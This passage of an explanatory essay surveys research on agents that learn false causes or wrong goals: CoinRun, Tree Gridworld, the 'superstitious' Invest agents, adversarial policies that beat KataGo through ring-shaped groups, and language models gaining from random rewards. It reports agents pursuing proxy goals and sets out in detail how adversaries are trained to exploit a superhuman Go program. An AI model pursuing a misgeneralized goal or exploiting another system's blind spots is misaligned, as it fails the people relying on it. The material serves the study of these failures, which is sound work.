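Reinforcement learning makes an agent try different actions. Langosco and colleagues used a standard method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), with a small bonus for trying different actions. This exploration changed how the character reached the coin but couldn't change where the coin lay, because the game fixed its position before the character's first move. The agent could hardly reach the end of a level without getting the coin, since the coin lay next to the wall and touching the coin ended the level. The intervention rate was therefore practically zero, however much the agent explored.

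The brake light was different because the policy's own driving separated it from the pedestrian. Whether a learner can correct a false cause by acting depends on whether its actions can affect the correlate.

In a game that Shah and colleagues call Tree Gridworld, an agent gets rewards for chopping down trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent is clumsy at first, so chopping more always earns more. Once it becomes skilled, it cuts down nearly all the trees, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time. Fast chopping no longer brings high reward, and the agent learns from the loss to leave enough trees standing. But when the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent wiped out the trees, and further learning could not bring them back.

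Training games may also be too short for an agent to break the correlation. In another game used by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always present, so concentrating on shields makes sense. In 200-step games, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, and shields then become useless. The agent trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step games. An agent trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step games.

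The agent trained on short games had received points for apples and never for shields. Its data therefore included the true cause of reward, but prioritizing shields worked well enough in 25-step games that training did not remove the habit.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce such errors, and they acknowledge that the examples give little evidence of how often the errors arise in practice. They also point out that every training environment has features that never change. In their hypothetical example, a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic learns to book restaurants for a user who likes to meet friends there. When the pandemic begins, it keeps booking restaurants even though the user would prefer a video call. Exploring the old training data more widely would not have exposed the assistant to a pandemic.

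### Wrong about causes or wrong about goals

An agent that runs past the coin might be pursuing reward and wrongly predicting that the end of the level will provide it, or it might be pursuing the end of the level itself, with no false belief. The agent would behave the same in either case, in every training level and in the test.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not separate these two agents. They use it to judge whether a goal guided a path or a fixed table of reactions to nearby squares produced it. They tested it on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led to the goal's old location after they had moved the goal, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a goal had guided the path. For a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the probability was about 0.07. The method can therefore show that behavior is directed at something,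 but not whether a false belief about reward caused it. It also becomes impractical in large environments.

Shah and colleagues also define a goal by behavior. They call a system's behavior consistent with a goal if the system does well at that goal, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. They require the system to be capable of the intended task, because otherwise the failure is one of skill.

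The CoinRun agent's network provides more definite evidence. It has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and is used in training to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is a causal error, because the end of the level does not produce the reward.

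The researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the character could pass through. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, so an actor that sought states with high predicted value would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the character went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The actor seems to have learned simply to move right, which the critic's false prediction cannot explain by itself.

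The critic's error bears on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals. The critic's only task is prediction, and training directly reduces its errors. Yet it was as wrong as the actor about where reward comes from, because its predictions had been accurate as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in training had determined whether color or shape mattered, so the choice is a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to reach lines.

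In another game, the agent needs a key to open each chest and gets a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so each extra key opened another chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It had learned that keys lead to reward, which was true in training but no longer held once chests became scarce.

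Shah and colleagues use an invented example to show that a wrong goal can itself result from an error about causes. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, stops and night travel that explain Alice's past choices. Alice chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a night flight with a stop for 4 and a day flight with a stop for 8. Suppose her real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for a night flight. The three options then score −10, −12 and −13. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 also put her choice first, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. An assistant that learns the second set of weights has misjudged why Alice chose her flight, so it looks for expensive night flights.

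One way to distinguish the two kinds of error would be to show the agent that its behavior no longer earns reward. If it was pursuing reward but was mistaken about the cause, it should change course. Shah and colleagues found such a case in an agent that others had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its input included its past reward and therefore the penalties.

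The agent seems to have learned the wrong goal of following its partner. But the partner was always right in training, so the agent never needed to learn that a penalty means the partner is wrong, and it may have been unable to use that evidence. Even this test therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct. The remedy may be the same either way, and the agent's builders proposed training it with a wider range of partners.

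### Waiting in a corner for the money

In CoinRun, the agent had no way to test its rule. Some agents keep a false rule that they could test. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained agents on games designed to mislead them. In one of these, Invest, an agent collects a few coins and can then invest them by walking up to one of three bankers. The banker takes the money, disappears and returns with more after a fixed number of ticks, the game's units of time:

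| Banker | Takes | Returns | Wait in ticks | Profit per tick of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.06 |

The best policy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. All five trained agents invested only with the green banker, then ran to a far corner on the right and waited. When the banker came back, they returned, invested again and ran back to the corner. Some agents always used the top corner and others the bottom one, though where they waited had no effect on the payout.

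Bontrager and colleagues compare this to Skinner's pigeons. They assume that an agent happened to wander into that corner after investing and was there when the reward arrived. Training then strengthened the whole sequence. An agent got no money if it did not invest, so it learned that investing was necessary, but it had little reason to learn that going to the corner was unnecessary.

Skinner's explanation may fit these agents better than it fits pigeons, since the algorithm strengthens whatever actions precede a reward. But accident cannot be the only influence, because all five agents chose a corner on the far right. The researchers noticed that the walk to the corner took about as long as the banker's absence. The algorithm learned from five steps at a time, so a payout after 30 ticks could not directly reinforce the investment. The agent first had to learn that some situation in between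 leads to the payout. Arriving in a particular corner at the right moment is easy to recognize, so the agent may have used it to keep time. That would also explain why none of the agents learned to use the slower bankers. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that they might have done so on a larger board.

Early in training, when the agents still moved at random, they sometimes invested with all three bankers and earned fairly high scores. They then learned that each investment brings an immediate loss, and gave up the blue banker, then the red and finally the green. They went back to the green banker only after they found a way to predict its payout.

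The corner habit reduced the agents' earnings. If the way back takes as long as the way there, the agent can invest once every 60 ticks instead of every 30, which halves its income from the green banker. The agents' average score in Invest was 69.6, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the results of their moves, scored 190.12. An agent could have discovered the loss by waiting next to the banker, but it would have had to give up a whole sequence of moves that earned money. Changing a single step would have made little difference. The agents trained for five million frames, and in early trials agents typically stopped changing within two million.

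### Exploration as a cure

These cases suggest when better exploration should help. Clare Lyle, Amy Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 using more robust exploration to resolve causal confusion in reinforcement learning. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, cites recent studies in which narrow exploration reinforced misleading correlations. An agent that deliberately varied its waiting place in Invest could learn that the corner is irrelevant. For CoinRun, someone would also have to vary the levels.

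*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more efficient way to vary training levels. The method trains the agent more often on levels with the highest estimated regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner has almost no regret in those mazes and high regret in the other 1%. The method therefore selects these exceptions, where the agent's rule fails, much more often than chance would, which raises the intervention rate.

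In the experiments, this method prevented goal misgeneralization even when exceptional levels were too rare for random selection to prevent it. In the maze with the cheese, every version of the method succeeded when 1% of levels were exceptional, and some versions succeeded with fewer. In the game with keys and chests, one way of estimating regret did not make the method select exceptional levels more often. The method also works only if the game can produce exceptional levels. If every possible maze has the cheese in the corner, running there never causes regret.

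Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the CoinRun agent without any new rewards. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved away from the end. From this experience, a proprietary algorithm called ACE derived two possible explanations of the earlier rewards, getting the coin and reaching the end. A person looked at one typical image for each and chose the coin. After further training with that explanation as its reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that pursued both explanations, without a person's choice, got it in 65.42%. The researchers present this as evidence that the problem is solvable, but their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also needed a person to choose between the coin and the end, because its experience did not contain that information.

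Another approach is to stop the agent from using the correlate. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues added misleading features to CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and tested an algorithm they call CausalPPO. They report that it closed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap. But CausalPPO is built to ignore such features, so the result shows how much an agent gains when it doesn't use the correlate. It does not show that an agent could learn on its own which features to ignore.

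## A superhuman Go program that misjudges ring-shaped groups

The agents in CoinRun and Invest played simple games, and a more skilled learner might not keep such errors. The board game Go can test this, because programs now play it far better than any human. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Adjacent stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last one. Much of the game therefore depends on judging which groups are safe.

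Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, treats a ring-shaped group as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. People who have played Go for only a few months might see the danger.

KataGo learns by self-play, training on games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses both outputs to search possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Training brings the suggestions closer to the moves the search preferred, and the estimates closer to the actual results. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it examines more than 128 positions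 per move.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started from random play, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones.

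The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which learned to exploit KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. This training took about a million games and 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

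In one game against the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary placed a small group that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, but it didn't, and it lost the game. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

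More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not protect it:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates could be off by more than ten percentage points because they rest on only 50 games each. But few users could search even 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while examining a million positions per move. Even when it examined a billion, it chose a losing move in all five. One likely reason is that the network guides the search, so if it rates the ring as safe, the search examines few of the continuations in which the ring dies.

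### Losing to beginners and beating other programs

The adversary plays badly. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about a novice's level over more than 2,300 games on an online server. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. This shows that it wins by exploiting a particular weakness of KataGo's.

Other programs have the weakness too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

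People can also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that others had set up. Pelrine also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

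### Why 57 million games did not expose the error

KataGo kept misjudging ring-shaped groups through self-play training, where its opponent always misjudged them too. There was good reason to expect self-play to remove such weaknesses, since each side gains by exploiting the other's mistakes, and idealized versions of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang and colleagues describe rings as possible but very uncommon in normal play. When one did occur, both sides evaluated it with the same network, which judged it safe, so its owner had no reason to defend it and the opponent had no reason to attack it. The ring then usually survived, which agreed with the network's estimate. As with the river ordeal, the belief could last because normal play rarely produced the situation that would refute it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially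 Robust?*, also consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration.

Self-play includes some random variation, but capturing a ring takes many coordinated moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs ten moves that the network considers pointless, and that random variation produces each of them 10% of the time. The whole sequence would then occur once in ten billion attempts. Ordinary fighting presumably captured some rings anyway. If this happened in one game in a million, KataGo would lose one game per million by misjudging rings. In the first section's terms, *L* is as large as it can be in Go, because each such mistake loses the whole game, but *e* is so small that training has almost nothing to correct.

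An opponent trained to beat KataGo raises *e* because it wins by creating positions that KataGo misjudges. It can also find errors that nobody suspects. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only when their adversary found it, whereas the designers of CoinRun had to know that the coin's position mattered before they could randomize it.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. He had spent hours adding pairs of examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo network that used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly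 different way.

Tseng and colleagues tested later networks from this program, in which the share of such games had grown to a few tenths of a percent. They also tried two repairs. In the first, KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds, and KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones, so they trained a transformer, which doesn't have that restriction, from scratch by self-play.

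Each time, they trained new adversaries against the repaired program:

| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
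| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. This brings one of the adversary's lost groups back to life. KataGo's network receives as input the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

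The nine rounds worked against known attacks. Each repaired version soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained with, if it examined 256 positions per move, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. The repair gave some protection against the adversary that won 81% of games in the table, which won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. It also made the program weaker in ordinary play, where it lost 66% of games to the original 2022 network with equal search.

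The transformer also makes the error, so convolution is not necessary for it. Even the original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one, which examined 512 positions per move. The adversary's share of computing is so large because the transformer had received far less training than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

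The newest network they attacked is from May 2024. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that same month, so it remains uncertain whether the programs of 2026 have the weakness. A result from another game suggests that playing strength alone would not show whether they do. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though the comparison used only one training run per agent.

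### A false rule or a gap in experience

KataGo may have learned a false rule about what keeps a group alive, or it may have seen too few rings to judge them. Wu's hypothesis, which favors the first explanation, is that information about liberties travels through the network from stone to stone, and that the network can't detect when it has come back around a ring to a stone it has already counted. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. The same method gives the right count for groups without loops, so it would have been accurate in nearly all of KataGo's training games.

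The best evidence for a specific error comes from pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues constructed to differ by only one or two stones, which close the ring in one position and leave it broken in the other. The change had little or no effect on the score, and none on which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best next moves were. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. This intervention on the ring shape shows that the shape itself affects the estimate. A few groups of units in the network responded strongly to the difference, and training on ring positions changed the same units.

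These tests do not confirm the double counting. KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so if Wu is right, the network overrides correct information. The transformer passes information around the board differently but also misjudges rings. KataGo's confidence is also weak evidence for a false rule, because it was just as confident when the first adversary tricked it into passing. In those games it put its chance of winning above 99.5% but won 1.2% of the time.

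The transformer provides some support for the other explanation, a gap in experience. KataGo had overcome a weakness in a complicated opening by training on positions people had constructed. The transformer did not train on those positions, and the weakness apparently emerged in its game against the professional Ryan Li, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Adding positions to KataGo's training also helped against particular attacks. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks that had beaten the December 2023 network. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games.

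But a program that had learned to judge liberties correctly should not be vulnerable again when the ring is larger or the stones inside it have a different shape. Tseng and colleagues found that these differences hardly affect how hard the attack is for a human to stop. Amateurs can defend against all of these ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring first. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without replacing the rule that fails on the others. On this reading, the false rule survived self-play because KataGo lacked experience with rings, and a limited amount of new experience did not remove the vulnerability because KataGo still relied on that rule.

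More varied experience might still correct the error. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks could make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle is the computing needed to find the attacks, which in their nine rounds was 18 times the amount needed to learn to defend against them. They also suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents, which could discover ring attacks and correct the error without a separate adversary.

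## Language models trained on random rewards

KataGo had to win to get its rewards, but Skinner's clock fed the pigeons whatever they did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) set up a close modern counterpart to Skinner's experiment by tossing a coin to decide which of a language model's answers to reward. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they trained, improved almost as much on a standard test as it did when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why.

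### One prompt, four answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the tokens in some answers and lowers it in others.

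The experiments by Shao and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO does not score individual steps.

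Suppose the model writes four answers to a geometry problem, and the coin rewards two of them. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes every advantage +1 or −1:

| Answer | Method | Correct | Advantage if correct answers earn the reward | Coin toss | Advantage from the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer code | Yes | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Computer code | Yes | +1 | 0 | −1 |
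| C | Words | No | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| D | Computer code | No | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The update favors A and B when rewards go to correct answers, but A and C when these coin tosses decide the rewards. The coin-toss update also makes code less likely overall, because it makes one answer with code more likely and two less likely. The opposite tosses were equally likely and would have had the reverse effect. There are six ways to reward two answers out of four, and each answer gets a reward in three of them, so its average advantage is zero. If all four tosses come out the same, every advantage is zero and nothing changes.

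Random rewards should not systematically improve a good model, because most of the answers they penalize are correct, as are most of the answers they reward. In Skinner's account of his pigeons, which Staddon and Simmelhag disputed, food strengthened a habit more than missed feedings weakened it. GRPO weakens answers as strongly as it strengthens them, so random rewards should move the model's habits at random, without favoring any of them.

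### Gains with the wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues drew 16 answers to each problem and trained for 300 steps. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in subjects such as algebra and number theory, of which it solved 49.4% before training. They also tried several other rewards:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
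| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points even when the chance of rewarding each answer was 70%, 30% or 0.1% instead of 50%. It did not change when no answers were rewarded, as the formula predicts.

They then trained eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the coin toss. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse with rewards unrelated to correctness. The OLMo models improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers.

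### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a Python program and then writing what it would output, although nothing runs the program. Before training on random rewards, the model did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. The training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

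If nothing else had changed, writing code that often would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain. This estimate is rough because the problems the model first answered in words may differ from the others. Something else probably improved too. For example, the model tended to repeat itself, and rewarding answers without repetition also raised its score.

The model might have written code mainly on easier problems, in which case code would accompany right answers without causing them. To test this, Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying that it would use Python. Its score rose by 15 points, to 64.4%, without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

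Some models already had the habit of writing code and would have done better without it. A version of OLMo trained to follow instructions wrote code in 98% of its answers. It got 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code. It got worse when Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer in the required format. When they also required that the answer not contain the word "python", its accuracy rose 8.9 points.

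Random rewards cannot separate good habits from bad ones in this way, because no habit reduces the model's reward. In the first section's terms, *L* is zero for every habit. The model that writes code 95.6% of the time acts as if code earned the reward, and its rewards could not teach it otherwise. But this lack of correction does not explain why the habit grew. A reward can favor a word directly, as one did when ChatGPT came to mention goblins, but random rewards do not favor any habit.

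### Whether clipping gives chance a direction

One possible explanation is clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO, the method that trained the CoinRun agents. GRPO updates the model several times on each batch of answers (eight in these experiments), so the model's token probabilities drift from those it had when it wrote the answers. Clipping limits this drift by no longer raising a rewarded token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its original value, and no longer lowering a penalized token's probability once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

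With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel out on average as long as a token stays between these limits. Above the upper limit, only the downward push remains, and below the lower limit, only the upward one. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back toward their old probability, but it does not treat common and rare tokens alike:

| Old probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Effect of clipping under random rewards |
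|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 | Can only push up, since no probability exceeds 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 | Pushes down after a rise of only 0.004 |

The downward push never affects a token the model already prefers, but it affects a rare token almost immediately. Training would therefore strengthen the model's existing preferences. Qwen2.5-Math-7B would write more code, which happens to help it.

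Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the model's own tokens rose, and so did its use of code. Without it, the average probability stayed roughly constant, and the model's score did not improve on average. The comparison is imperfect, because in two of the three ways they removed clipping, the model also made only one update per batch, an eighth as many as with clipping. When they simply switched clipping off, the results varied widely, and some runs reached high scores by chance. In 2025 they offered clipping as a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work, but in a revised abstract of February 2026 they present it as their explanation.

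In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how much clipping at the upper limit can alter an update, and conclude that clipping gives no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They agree that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but find that greater predictability alone doesn't improve performance. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with what Shao and colleagues found.

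Chen and colleagues attribute the results to the strength of the starting model. If three of the model's four answers are correct and random rewards go to two of the four, they reward 0.5 wrong answers on average. If only one answer is correct, they reward 1.5. Random rewards therefore do less damage to a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues think it is more likely to improve. The arithmetic explains well why weak models get worse, but not why strong models would improve, since random rewards also penalize more correct answers when the model produces more of them.

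Other researchers have found no gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and others, in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty checking programs. They measure how informative a checker is by subtracting from 1 both the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. A checker that flips a fair coin scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and in theory a model should learn nothing from it. In one study they describe, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the model that gained 21.4 points. It reached 72.02% on MATH-500 when they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. When they reversed 50%, it learned nothing.

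### Problems the model had seen before

The gains might also come from contamination. Language models train on enormous amounts of web text, which may include the problems researchers later use to test them. A model contaminated in this way can score well by reproducing memorized answers.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorization by showing models the first 60% of each problem's text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining 40% word for word for 54.60% of MATH-500 problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.80%. From the partial text, Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly, and Llama 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after these models, neither completed any problem word for word, and Qwen answered 2% correctly.

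This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included much of MATH-500. It doesn't yet show that random rewards work by bringing back memorized answers, because the model had already memorized them before the random-reward training and still solved only 49.4% of the problems. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the low starting score to the prompt format. Qwen's official chat format, which marks who is speaking, sharply lowers the scores of models that have not been trained on conversations. They argue that much of the apparent gain comes from the model getting used to this format, after which it does about as well as it would have without the format.

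To test random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that required evaluating a long expression. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers soon damaged the model's ability. They conclude that contamination is the main reason for the gains on MATH-500. Results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this conclusion. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models, rewards not based on correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

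In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the network. As training on wrong rewards went on, Qwen got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular units in its middle layers, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

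However, for these tests they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems it newly solved by writing code. The model improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues think this gain may come from better formatting or from abilities the model already had.

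### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that unused ability matters more generally. They used two published checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. One came from the end of pre-training, when the model had learned mostly from web text, and the other from shortly afterwards, when it had begun to train on better and more task-focused text. They tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, so it could not have memorized the answers.

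Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on each set with identical coin tosses. They repeated this 16 times for each combination:

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain in points | Best final score of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
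| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards. Chen and colleagues' mechanism cannot account for this difference, because the coin flips rewarded the same wrong answers for both checkpoints. But the later checkpoint was also stronger at the start, so strength could still matter in some other way.

The best scores are misleading about the size of the effect. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points. The mean gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average. The gains were more even when the later checkpoint trained on its own answers, averaging nearly 12 points even without the best run.

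In another experiment, the checkpoints wrote new answers as they trained, and random rewards raised the later checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have stayed, on average, near the starting score. Across twelve checkpoints from this later phase of training, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average. Random rewards raised the earlier checkpoint's score by 4.3 points, whereas correct rewards raised it by 79.5.

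Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct, provided that nobody uses the correct answers to select runs or to decide when to stop. A researcher who trains 16 models on coin tosses and keeps the one with the highest score breaks this condition. Random rewards change each model differently, and the researcher has used the correct answers to pick the model whose changes happened to help most. The best run can show what the model is able to learn, but only the mean across runs shows the expected effect of random rewards.

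The researchers also tested whether the model needs real problems. They replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run out of 32. When they removed the instruction as well, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. Comparing the best runs is fair because both conditions had 32 chances at a lucky result. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

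Because the prompts contained no problems, the model could not have been practicing ones it remembered. It apparently needed only a cue to behave as it does when solving math problems, and the training made some of that behavior more reliable. Mao and colleagues concede that the effect could be shallow, such as a better way of choosing tokens. They also describe work by Clay and others (2026), in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were math problems. With ordinary chat prompts, the model hardly improved on one math test and did worse on another.

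These explanations are partly compatible. A model may have memorized test problems and also have a useful habit, and training on random rewards could strengthen both. Contamination explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 but not OLMo-2's gains on new problems. The evidence for clipping is weaker, and probably no single mechanism explains every case.

### Random rewards as a control

A researcher who trains a model with a new kind of reward and sees its score rise may credit the reward. This is the same mistake made by the person who presses the button on every trial and never sees what happens without a press. Training the same model on random rewards provides the missing comparison. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so 7.7 points of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

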